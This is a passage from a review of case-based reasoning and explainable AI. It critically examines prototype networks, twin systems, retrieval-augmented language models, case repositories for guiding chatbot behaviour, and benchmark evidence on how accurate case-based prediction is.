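The requirement is strict because the program checks every combination of activations within the limits, including some that no photograph could produce. Fewer prototypes might be enough for real images. People don't usually meet this standard either. A doctor who names three signs of a disease hasn't ruled out every possible patient who has the same signs but a different illness. Still, a user would be wrong to think that the prediction rests only on the few prototypes on the screen. For birds, hundreds more can be missing from the explanation.

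An extension published in August 2026 covers networks that measure similarity in other ways. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, compared five designs on birds, here with the first method:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian version of ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
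| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

The most accurate network, TesNet, needed far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, so a network can give shorter explanations without losing accuracy. PIP-Net's lists are short partly because most of its weights are zero and none is negative. Few prototypes can affect the predicted class, and no activation can exceed 1, which limits how much the remaining prototypes could add to another class's score. Its shortest average list for flowers still had 103 prototypes.

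Janusz and colleagues point out that PIP-Net's prototypes may not correspond to any real training patch, so its short lists are less clearly lists of past examples. The distance methods remain slow, and they ran out of time on the bird dataset for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

### Radiologists who mark the relevant region

Experts can influence what a prototype network learns. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) wanted to classify the edges of breast masses in mammograms, because a mass with spikes radiating from its edge is more likely to be cancer than one with a clear outline. They first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet, which was accurate on the validation images but used parts of the image unrelated to the edge.

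A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the edge on 30 images. The researchers turned each drawing into a mask, m, which is 0 at the relevant pixels and 1 everywhere else. If A is the map of a prototype's similarity across the image, training adds this penalty for each marked image:

penalty = sum of ‖m ⊙ A‖ for prototypes of the right edge type + sum of ‖A‖ for all other prototypes

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two maps pixel by pixel, and ‖ ‖ measures the overall size of the result. The penalty therefore applies to a prototype of the right type only where it is active outside the area the radiologist marked as the edge, and to a prototype of the wrong type wherever it is active. For images with only a box around the mass, the penalty applies outside the box.

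The researchers also changed how the network calculates an activation. It averages the nine best of 196 patches instead of taking the single best, since spikes can appear at several points on an edge. They tested it on 78 images with three types of edge:

| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Opaque network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for type of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Share of the most active area inside the mass | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 or 0.53 |
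| Share on the part the radiologist marked | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 or 0.24 |

The opaque network has two values in the lower rows because the researchers used two post-hoc methods to estimate where its evidence came from. Those values may partly reflect errors in the methods.

The difference in accuracy is uncertain with so few images, but the most active area moved substantially. Nearly all of it lies inside the mass in the new model, compared with half in ProtoPNet. More than half of the new model's most active area still lies outside the part the radiologist marked. The new model differs from ProtoPNet in both the marks and the averaging, so the comparison combines their effects, although Barnett and colleagues say the marks improved both accuracy and explanations.

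The system then predicts cancer from the scores for the three edge types alone, with a formula short enough to print:

cancer score = −16 × clear edge − 10 × blurred edge + 6 × spiked edge

On 75 images, this gave an AUROC of 0.84. The opaque network, which could use the whole image, reached 0.87, and radiologists with more information about the patients reached 0.91. A doctor can follow the formula easily, but the three scores that go into it still depend on the embedding.

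### Rejecting a bad prototype

Marking images by hand takes time, and an expert may not know in advance what a network will get wrong. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) describes ProtoPDebug, which has the expert check the prototypes after training. The expert looks at each prototype beside the images it matches best and clicks on any prototype that responds to something irrelevant. The program then retrains the network to avoid those prototypes. One click can replace marks on several images, because the same prototype is active in all of them.

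The retraining can take hours and may not work. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it by preparing many good models in advance. A *Rashomon set* is the set of models that perform about equally well on the same task. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and varies only the weights in the last layer. If w* is the best set of weights, the loss for any other set w is approximately

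loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is a matrix that describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. All the weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around w*. To reject a prototype, the program looks for a point in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is one, the user gets a different model of similar quality within seconds. If there is none, the program reports that the prototype can't be removed without losing too much accuracy.

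The researchers tested this on a network they had spoiled deliberately. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each, and the network learned prototypes that matched the squares. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove those prototypes with Proto-RSet. Participants removed 81 on average and took 34 minutes. The researchers gave the same choices to other methods:

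| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 |
| Retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. Retraining the last layer did almost as well on these measures, but in other tests some of the "removed" prototypes still influenced predictions. With Proto-RSet, participants removed a known fault with almost no loss of accuracy, but they didn't make the network more accurate. They also knew what to look for, and coloured squares are much easier to spot than a subtle medical error.

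Removing a prototype changes only the last layer. In one example, when a user rejected a prototype, the weight of a quite different prototype roughly doubled to compensate. The backbone still encodes the rejected information, and a remaining prototype could respond to it, so the expert has to check the new model as well.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried their method on photographs of skin lesions. Their network had 21 prototypes, and they judged that ten either missed the lesion or repeated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet flagged the tenth as necessary. When the researchers removed it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

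The warning is useful, but it shows only that the network's accuracy on these photographs depends on the tenth prototype, not that the prototype is medically sound. If a clinic placed a ruler beside the lesions its doctors found most worrying, a prototype that matches rulers would help predict cancer in that clinic's photographs, and removing it would lower the measured accuracy. A dermatologist could still be right to reject it, because the network may have to work in a clinic that doesn't use rulers.

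## Past cases paired with an opaque model

An organisation that already has an accurate black-box model can keep it and use past cases alongside it. A bank could show analysts similar past transactions next to each alert from its fraud detector, or a law firm could give a language model a few relevant cases with each question. In both examples people can look at real cases, but an opaque model still produces the alert or the answer.

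### Twin systems

Suppose a neural network predicts house prices accurately, but nobody can follow how. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes how to explain the network's predictions with a *twin system*, which pairs the network with a case-based system whose cases are the houses the network was trained on. A program works out how much each feature, such as size or location, affects the network's predictions, and the case-based system uses these numbers as its feature weights. When the network predicts a price, the case-based system retrieves the houses most similar under those weights. The user can then see that similar houses sold for about the predicted price.

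In a true twin system, the network makes every prediction and the case-based system only explains them. A case-based system that borrows a network's weights but predicts for itself doesn't count. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers on true twins, describing 21 different systems.

A Korean group that built some of the first twins around 1999 tested several ways of getting the weights. One of them, *sensitivity*, sets a feature to zero and measures how much the prediction changes. If f(x) is the network's prediction for case x, the weight of a feature is

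weight = average of |f(x) − f(x with the feature set to 0)| over all training cases

These weights are *global*, meaning they are the same for every query. *Local* weights vary from query to query, so they can reflect that an extra bedroom affects the price of a small flat more than the price of a mansion.

### Local weights for a blood-alcohol network

*A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) presents a local method for a network that predicts a person's blood alcohol level. The level rises while the body absorbs alcohol and then falls, so no single weight for time suits every query.

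Their program invents people who closely resemble the person in the query by changing one feature at a time, and runs the network on each one to get a prediction. It then fits a linear formula to these predictions, giving more influence to the invented people closest to the query. The program uses the size of each coefficient as that feature's weight when it searches the real training data.

In one example, the network predicts an alcohol level of 26 for a 79 kg man who drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The program retrieves the case of a 70 kg man who drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. It attributes his lower level to the longer time and the smaller amount. For a man who drank nothing, the program finds that only the amount matters, which is obviously right.

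The text attributes the gap between 26 and 21 to differences between the two men, but 21 comes from the data and 26 is a prediction, so part of the gap could be the network's error. The text also leaves out the 9 kg difference in weight because the formula gave it little effect, although another example mentions a difference of only 5 kg. A reader can't tell whether the formula really changed that much from one man to the other.

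Nugent and Cunningham prefer cases to the more common approach of describing a black box with rules or a decision tree. Such a description has to become more complicated to match the black box more closely, whereas a retrieved case is equally easy to read however complex the model is. But the case is only as relevant as the weights used to select it, and local weights may not be worth the extra effort. Keane and Kenny report that when later researchers took weights from LIME, a newer method that works in much the same way, the results were not appreciably better than with popular global weights.

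### Measuring whether a twin matches its network

A twin's *fidelity* is how closely it matches the network. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) measured it by checking whether the retrieved neighbours gave the same prediction as the network. A twin that repeats the network's mistakes therefore scores better than one that corrects them.

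The most faithful method they tested, COLE, compares cases by their *contributions*. A contribution is the activation of one of the network's internal units multiplied by the strength of its connection to the predicted class. Suppose a network with two such units predicts a long hospital stay, and the connection strengths are 0.1 and 2:

| Patient | Activations | Contributions | Score for "long stay" |
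|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4 and 1 | 0.4 and 2 | 2.4 |
| J | 4 and 0 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.4 |
| K | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 2 | 2.1 |

J is closer to the query in activations, but it differs in the unit that matters most, so it gets a much lower score. K is closer in contributions and gets nearly the same score as the query.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) treats close agreement between a twin and its network as credible evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides. But the score for a class is the sum of its contributions (plus a constant), so cases with similar contributions must get similar scores, and some of the agreement is built into the method. Two models can also agree for different reasons, as with ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS. If older patients are usually frailer, a twin that relies on age will often agree with a network that relies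 on frailty.

### Agreeing with a prediction without causing it

Even with perfect fidelity, the retrieved case doesn't produce the prediction. If a twin retrieves patient C and the hospital then corrects the recorded length of C's stay, the network's prediction won't change until someone retrains the network.

C may have influenced the network during training, but a twin, unlike influence functions, doesn't estimate by how much. Keane and Kenny accept that their explanations are post-hoc. They distinguish showing how a system reached its answer from giving reasons for the answer afterwards, and put twins in the second group. A statistics blog post, *Not being able to say why you see a 2* (2021), contains a harsher criticism, that explanations of black boxes can become "stories" that fit the predictions but have no direct connection to what the model does.

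A twin can still help a developer find faults. In one of Keane and Kenny's examples, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and its twin retrieves training images that look like a 6 but are labelled 0. The developer can check those labels, correct any that are wrong, and retrain the network to test whether they caused the mistake.

Twins can also show what would change a prediction. In Keane and colleagues' example, a network predicts that a farm will grow 23 tons of grass next week, and the farmer asks why it won't be more. A *counterfactual* explanation might be that doubling the fertiliser would raise the prediction to 28 tons. A program can construct one by finding two similar stored cases that have different outcomes but differ in at most two features, then changing the same features in the query. The suggested values are realistic because they come from real cases. But the explanation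 describes the network, and the farmer's grass may not respond to fertiliser as the network predicts.

### Fraud alerts at a Dutch bank

Past cases can also help people judge whether a prediction is right without explaining how the model made it. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, designed a display for analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, who check transactions that a model has flagged as possible fraud. The display shows the flagged transaction and similar past transactions as points on a chart, with more similar transactions closer together. The colour of each past transaction shows whether it was fraud. If most of the nearby past transactions were not fraud, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert.

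The researchers tried four ways of measuring similarity. The simplest compares the transactions' features, but the model may treat two nearly identical transactions very differently. For example, if a decision tree first splits on whether the amount is over $10,000, payments of $9,900 and $10,100 go down different branches. Another measure therefore compares SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the model's score. The last two compare features but weight them by their SHAP importance, one using importance across all the data and the other using importance for the alert in question.

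To test the display, Weerts and colleagues first used a formula to simulate an analyst. The analyst's confidence that an alert is fraud is the share of its neighbours that were fraud, with each neighbour weighted by one divided by its distance. Suppose the nearest neighbour, at distance 1, was fraud, and two others, at distances 2 and 4, were not. The confidence is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.57. Without the weights, it would be 0.33.

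The researchers compared this confidence with the model's own on the bank's data and three public datasets, using between 1 and 500 neighbours. They measured how well each one ranked true alerts above false ones. The simulated analyst mostly did better than the model on the bank's data and two of the public datasets, but did worse on average on the third. SHAP values worked best on three of the four datasets, and ignoring the distances gave the worst results on all four. On the bank's data and one public dataset, the simulated analyst typically needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model, so showing only the closest case may not be enough.

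The comparison somewhat favours the simulated analyst. The model learned only from the training data, but the analyst's past transactions also included the test data, with their true outcomes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra data. Real analysts also wouldn't follow a formula so exactly.

Four of the bank's fraud analysts then tried the display. They rated it 5.64 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.96 on a second scale, apparently for ease of use. The ratings are encouraging, but the researchers didn't measure whether the analysts made better decisions with it.

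### Language models that answer from retrieved cases

Language models can set up similarity measures and find the factors in legal cases, and they can also use retrieved cases to write an answer. This is a form of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The model then adapts the retrieved cases to the new problem, so nobody has to write adaptation rules.

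Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues (2024), in *CBR-RAG*, built an early system of this kind for questions about Australian law. Each of its 2,084 cases contains a question, a supporting passage from a legal document, the names and other identifiers in that passage, and an answer. One case, for example, asks what counts as "reasonable grounds" for searching someone without a warrant. The best version of the system compares a new question with three parts of each case:

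similarity = 0.25 × similarity to the old question + 0.40 × similarity to the passage + 0.35 × similarity to the names

The weights are easy to read, but the three similarities come from embeddings. The system puts the most similar cases in the prompt and instructs the model to use them in its answer. The system doesn't store the new answer.

The researchers tested this on 32 questions and measured how similar each answer's embedding was to that of a reference answer. The average similarity was 0.8967 with no cases and 0.9141 with three full cases, an improvement of about 2%. They attribute the high score without cases to the model already knowing about most of the topics. Mistral-7B wrote both the tested answers and the reference answers, which may have raised all the scores.

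Each test question came from a pair of stored cases, so the case base always contained relevant material, which real users can't count on. The measure can also miss legal errors, because two answers can have very similar embeddings even if one contains an error. Wiratunga and colleagues suggest having a legal expert assess the answers next.

### Agents that store their own cases

Later systems also store new cases, so that an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks with tools, can learn from its own work. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) describes a version of one agent, Memento, for mathematics problems. After each problem, Memento stores the question, the solution and a reward based on whether the answer was correct. For a new problem, it retrieves the three stored problems with the most similar embeddings and adds their main steps and answers to the prompt. The language model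 doesn't change, so the agent learns only through its stored cases.

Storing every case eventually fills the case base with repetitive or poor ones, which is the utility problem again. The data-science agent in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) runs five quality checks on each new case and removes near-duplicates. It stores working program code with each case and uses a rule of thumb to detect whether it reused a retrieved case.

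Some agents keep only the lessons from past tasks. In *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent turns each finished task into background knowledge, warnings, reusable methods and an ordered set of examples. If a task fails because some data had the wrong format, the agent might store a reminder to check formats. Other agents can read these lessons too. The method matched or beat four simpler ways of prompting on all six types of task tested. But a reminder to check formats is a rule, and users need a link to the original task to see where it came from.

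*EXAR* (2025), by Bergmann, Brand and colleagues, proposes a design in which separate agents retrieve, adapt and verify solutions. Each item in its long-term memory has a confidence score and a record of where it came from. Bergmann and colleagues argue that the reasoning becomes easier to interpret and audit because users can trace each output back to specific retrieved cases.

### What a log can and cannot record

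A log can record which cases the system retrieved, their similarity scores, the exact prompt and the answer. If an answer repeats a mistake from an old case, a developer can find that case and correct it. This is an advantage over a language model that relies only on its training.

But the log doesn't show how the model used the cases. It might have adapted one of them, combined several, or ignored them all and answered from what it learned in training. In the CBR-RAG test, the model's answers were almost as good without any cases, so three cases in the log don't prove that the answer came from them. The model can be asked which cases it used, but its reply is also generated text and may be wrong.

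As with a learned adjustment, a developer can change the outcome of a retrieved case and check whether the answer changes. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the developer has to run each version several times. Even if the answer changes, the developer doesn't know how the model combined that case with everything else.

### Step-by-step comparison with known risks

Developers can also tell the model how to work through the retrieved material. McConomy, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, tested this on ten invented plans for using AI in real estate. The models had to pick the ten most relevant patterns from a list of 87 risk patterns. One pattern describes how a system can disadvantage a protected group by using features correlated with membership in that group. It gives the conditions that make this likely, the way the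 harm comes about, and the evidence.

All the prompts contained the same 87 patterns but different instructions. In the case-based version, the model first had to choose 15 candidate patterns. For each one, it had to mark every condition as present, partly present or absent, and quote evidence from the plan. It then had to trace how the harm could happen there, list what would make it more or less likely, and give a score.

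An expert had chosen the five most important risks for each plan in advance. The table shows how many of these were among the model's ten, on average over 30 runs:

| Instructions | Grok | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and rank the risks | 53% | 50% | 55% |
| Think step by step | 57% | 44% | 47% |
| Case-based breakdown | 83% | 45% | no usable answer |
| Debate between several roles | 51% | 47% | 48% |

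Choosing ten patterns at random would find about 11% of the expert's risks. The case-based breakdown helped Grok a great deal, but GPT-4o did no better with it. DeepSeek R1 wrote so much reasoning that it reached its output limit before giving an answer. McConomy and colleagues conclude that developers have to test such instructions separately on each model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are now old, and newer models may respond differently, which is another reason to test.

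The expert was also the study's lead author. McConomy and colleagues argue that any personal bias would affect all four kinds of instructions equally. That may not be true. If the lead author's view of risk also shaped the breakdown, a model that followed the breakdown closely would be more likely to choose the same risks as the lead author. The researchers also say their method isn't yet a formal case-based system. Its patterns are general descriptions drawn from many incidents and research papers, and it has no defined similarity measure.

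If the model marks a condition as present and quotes a sentence from the plan, the breakdown lets a reviewer check whether the sentence supports it. This only shows whether the stated reason is a good one, because the model could have favoured that risk for another reason and then found a suitable quotation.

### Case repositories for guiding AI behaviour

Cases can also show an AI system how people want it to behave. Developers often train models with general principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a model learns from feedback based on a written list of rules. But a principle such as "be helpful and avoid harm" doesn't settle how much legal advice a chatbot should give. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes supplementing such principles with a collection of example questions and people's judgements of which answers are appropriate.

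The researchers started with 33 legal questions, many of them from the online forum Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and shows advertisements asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The researchers then held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who considered five kinds of response: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. The experts also named the *dimensions* that affected their choice. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play the games, and whether the advertisers also collect data.

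A language model, GPT-4, then varies the question along one dimension at a time. For the last dimension, it wrote three versions: the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of response would be, and can correct versions that make no sense.

The experts decide what the cases should record, as a surgeon might for a hospital's case base, but they don't have to write rules or set weights. The ratings show whether a difference matters. If people prefer a specific answer in all three versions, the advertisers' data collection probably doesn't affect how the chatbot should respond. But varying one dimension at a time can miss combinations, since data sharing might matter only when the players are children.

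*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model facing a new request to a judge deciding a new case. Precedents make a general rule more precise, but they sometimes support several answers, and the judge must then turn to values such as justice. Caputo therefore wants AI developers to pay closer attention to how rules and cases work together. Feng and colleagues likewise see their repository as an addition to written principles.

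Their paper proposes a way to build a repository of cases but doesn't test whether the repository improves a model's behaviour. Developers can use the same repository with different models because the cases remain outside the model. But if a model receives the cases in its prompt, nobody can be sure that it follows them.

### Which claims survive

The table compares what advocates say about case-based reasoning with what remains true when an opaque model makes the prediction or writes the answer.

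| Claim | Cases shown beside a black box | Cases given to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction comes from the cases on the screen | No, although they may have been part of the training data | Uncertain, because the model can ignore them |
| The cases are real records | Yes, if the system retrieves them unchanged | Yes, unless a model wrote or summarised them |
| People can follow why the system chose these cases | Yes, if the features and weights are readable | Usually only in part, because most systems compare embeddings |
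| Correcting a case corrects later predictions | Only after retraining | Possibly at once, but the developer has to check |

The cases do not reveal the actual basis of a twin's prediction, and no one has proven that they do for language models. They are still useful as evidence. A fraud analyst can learn that similar alerts were false, and a lawyer can read the passage given to a language model and check whether it supports the answer. Neither needs to know how the model works, but both need to know that the cases are there to test the answer and may not be the reason for it.

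## How accurate case-based prediction is

A bank that keeps its black-box fraud detector and shows past cases beside it presumably thinks the detector predicts better than the cases alone would. The American defence research agency DARPA built a similar assumption into its explainable-AI programme. According to *Investigating the duality of CBR* (Goel, 2023), DARPA presented a trade-off in which models that perform better are harder to explain. A 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, still says that explainability generally falls as accuracy rises.

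Rudin and colleagues deny that there is any scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They argue that most methods predict about equally well on tabular data, where even logistic regression is often hard to beat. If many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Their example is COMPAS, which seems to be no more accurate than a decision tree with a couple of variables. They also argue that people who understand a model can find and correct mistakes in the data, which makes the model more accurate in practice. But they accept that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy.

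Direct tests of whether interpretable models are less accurate give mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study of 16 drug-research tasks, in which black-box models were slightly more accurate than interpretable ones. Another study, of real policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable model fitted to the same outcomes.

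These results don't show how accurate case-based reasoning is, because most of the interpretable models in them were other kinds, such as decision trees. Nearest-neighbour methods also have their own weaknesses.

### Irrelevant attributes, sparse regions and rare outcomes

A decision tree can leave out an attribute that doesn't help, but a nearest-neighbour system with equal weights uses every attribute. Suppose a hospital records three yes-or-no attributes that determine how long patients stay and 20 that are unrelated to it, such as whether the patient was born in an even-numbered year. One stored patient matches the query on all three useful attributes, and 100 others match on none of them. If each useless attribute matches by chance half the time, about two of those 100 patients will match on 15 or more of the 20. The chance that at least one of the 100 will outrank the patient who should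 have come first is roughly four in five.

An expert can solve the problem by giving the 20 useless attributes a weight of zero before the hospital has collected any cases, while a program has to learn this from outcomes. In a small case base, a useless attribute can look useful by chance, and about one in 20 useless attributes would pass the usual 5% significance test. A good expert-made measure therefore helps most when there are few cases. With thousands of cases, chance patterns matter less, and a program can also find combinations that the experts missed.

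Predictions are also less accurate where cases are sparse. If hospital stays get longer with age and the oldest stored patient is 80, every neighbour of a 95-year-old is younger, so a prediction that averages their stays will probably be too short. A fitted formula can continue the trend beyond 80, although the trend may not hold there.

Rare outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose 2% of patients like the new one have a certain complication. There is an 82% chance that none of the ten nearest patients had it, in which case the system estimates the risk as zero. Even when the true risk is 30%, there is only about a 1 in 20 chance that more than half of the ten nearest patients had the complication, so a majority vote misses nearly all the new patients who will have it.

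### Screening for Parkinson's disease

*CogCBR* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a case-based system on 66 people with Parkinson's disease and 49 healthy people, who walked in insoles that measure pressure. Of 41 attributes of each person's walk, the system kept the 18 most closely related to the diagnosis. A random forest, not experts, set the weights of these attributes, and the system predicted each person's diagnosis by a vote among the seven most similar cases.

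The system's AUROC of 0.861 was higher than those of all 16 methods the researchers compared it with. However, they had chosen 18 attributes and seven neighbours because these gave the best score on the same people, while the general-purpose machine-learning methods mostly ran with default settings. They then repeated the test and tuned each method only on the training data. They did the same with a second dataset of 39 people with Parkinson's, Huntington's or motor neurone disease and 16 healthy people:

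| Method | AUROC, 115 people | AUROC, 55 people |
|---|---|---|
| CogCBR | 0.842 | 0.835 |
| Boosted trees | 0.836 | 0.819 |
| Logistic regression | 0.785 | 0.817 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.913 |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 0.731 | 0.883 |

*Boosted trees* are many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. CogCBR beat them by only 0.006 on the first dataset, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.093 across the ten groups of test subjects. On the second dataset it came fifth, behind plain nearest neighbours. Neither ranking is reliable with so few people. The researchers also trained the methods on the first dataset and tested them on the second, using only the attributes both had. CogCBR scored 0.737 and logistic regression 0.832.

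The evaluation doesn't compare the system with walking speed alone. On average, the people with Parkinson's walked 1.24 standard deviations more slowly than the healthy people. If speeds follow a bell curve in each group, speed alone would give an AUROC of about 0.81. Timing people's walks with a stopwatch might therefore identify these patients, who already had a diagnosis, almost as well as the system does.

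The study supports the point about irrelevant attributes. The score fell from 0.861 to 0.801 when all 41 attributes were used, although the loss was only 0.027 in another of the paper's tests. Of the five distance measures the researchers tried, the one learned from the data did worst, which they attribute to the small number of people in the data.

Liu and colleagues also checked *calibration*, or how well stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about 70 of every 100 people given a 70% risk should have the disease. The probabilities from the vote were off by about 10 percentage points on average. A standard correction reduced the error to 4 points, but accuracy fell from 76% to 66%, a large loss for a screening tool.

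### Complications after heart surgery

*A Patient Similarity Network (CHDmap) to Predict Outcomes After Congenital Heart Surgery* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger case base of 4,774 operations at a children's hospital in Hangzhou. CHDmap measures the distance between two patients as a weighted sum of their distances in ultrasound measurements, diagnoses, condition before surgery and the operation itself. It compares diagnoses using a hierarchy of 436 heart conditions that the team drew up from clinical guidelines.

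The researchers tested it on 256 later operations, which is closer to real use than a random split because a hospital always has to predict future patients from past ones. Complications followed 48 of these operations, so a system that always predicted "no complication" would be right 81% of the time:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of complications found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict none | 81% | 0% | 0.50 |
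| Vote of similar patients, six versions | 83–86% | 42–50% | 0.74–0.77 |
| Logistic regression trained on similar patients, six versions | 81% | 58–67% | 0.80–0.81 |
| Logistic regression trained on as many random patients | 81% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Three clinicians, average | 82% | 42% | – |

The vote matched or beat the clinicians' average on accuracy and on the share of complications found, but its best AUROC was no better than logistic regression's when the regression was trained on random patients. Training the regression on similar patients helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few complications that finding one more raises the share found by two percentage points. The highest score, 0.810, is probably a little optimistic because it is the best of six versions' scores on the test patients.

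The comparison leaves out the strongest competitors. The researchers didn't train a logistic regression on all 4,774 operations or test boosted trees. They also left out their own earlier machine-learning models, although they say those models' results improved with complexity. They didn't check calibration either, which matters to a doctor who has to tell parents how likely a complication is.

The vote did better at predicting which of four ranges a child's time on a ventilator would fall into. It was right for 80% to 86% of patients, while always choosing the shortest range would have been right for 70%.

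### Financial risk without expert knowledge

Li, Paraschiv and Sermpinis (2021), in *A Data-driven Explainable Case-based Reasoning Approach for Financial Risk Detection*, designed a system that needs no expert to set the similarity measure. It calculates the feature weights in six different ways and uses a search algorithm to find the best local similarity curves for each. It then keeps whichever version does best in validation. The researchers compared it with six other methods on five public datasets. Each figure below is an average over ten samples with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes:

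| Dataset | Records in each sample | Case-based, learned measure | Case-based, equal weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 984 | 94.1% | 92.1% | 94.0% (logistic regression) |
| Card default | 13,272 | 68.4% | 66.6% | 69.9% (neural network) |
| German credit | 600 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% (lasso regression) |
| Bank customers leaving | 3,254 | 75.4% | 71.3% | 74.9% (neural network) |
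| Companies in distress | 272 | 83.6% | 75.8% | 83.3% (lasso regression) |

Learning the measure clearly helped, especially on the last two datasets. The system also came first in the overall ranking, which combined seven scores across all the datasets. But it won three datasets by half a percentage point or less and lost the other two by more. It was not compared with a random forest or boosted trees. The researchers used significance tests that assume the samples are independent, but the ten samples from each dataset share all their rarer cases. For example, the same 136 distressed companies appear in every sample. The tests therefore overstate how certain the differences are.

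Balancing the data also makes the fraud result look more useful than it is. Only 492 of the original 284,807 card transactions were fraudulent. The system caught 91% of the frauds and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the honest transactions. At those rates, it would flag about 450 frauds and 7,500 honest transactions in the full dataset, so only about 6% of its alerts would be right. The paper reports that 98% of alerts were right, because about half of the transactions in its tests were fraudulent. The other methods would have the same problem.

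### Separate weights for each group of borrowers

Goel tried to predict credit defaults more accurately by using different weights for different kinds of customer. The data were 30,000 credit records with 23 attributes. With a single set of weights learned from the data, the system was right 79.8% of the time. Goel then divided the records into three clusters of similar customers and learned separate weights for each, which raised accuracy to 81.4%.

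The improvement of 1.6 percentage points is small, but with so many records it is very unlikely to be chance, and a significance test confirmed this. The records seem to come from the same source as the card default dataset above, in which 77.9% of customers didn't default. If so, predicting that everyone will pay would be almost as accurate as the original system. Accuracy is the only score reported, so it is unclear how many defaults either version identified, and there is no comparison with a black box.

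The new version is harder to read because it has 69 weights instead of 23, and a rule for assigning each customer to a cluster. Someone checking a single decision needs only the 23 weights for that customer's cluster, but also has to understand why the customer belongs there. Two almost identical customers on either side of a cluster boundary could get different weights, neighbours and predictions.

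Goel plans to measure how much harder the extra weights make the system to understand by counting the pieces of information a reader must handle, since people can manage only about seven at a time. By that standard, even 23 weights are too many to take in at once, whereas the clinicians in Singapore agreed on nine ratings. The work is preliminary, and a planned user study would test whether the extra weights make the system harder to understand.

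### Nearest neighbours in tabular benchmarks

Large benchmarks avoid some of the problems of these small studies. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 of 1,053 datasets used in earlier research for their benchmark, *TabArena*, after removing duplicates, artificial tasks and data with serious flaws. *TabArena* tries up to 200 additional settings for most methods and chooses among them using only the training data. It also combines several tuned versions of a method into an *ensemble*.

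The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means that a method is expected to win ten comparisons for every one it loses. Elo counts how often a method wins but not by how much. The last column below shows how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average. The figures come from the October 2026 ranking of 99 methods in Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), *TabAbax*:

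| Method | Type | Elo | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 8% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 17% |
| ModernNCA | Nearest neighbours with a learned embedding | 1,368 | 18% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 18% |
| EBM | Interpretable additive model | 1,254 | 21% |
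| Plain nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours | 993 | 29% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear model | 988 | 34% |

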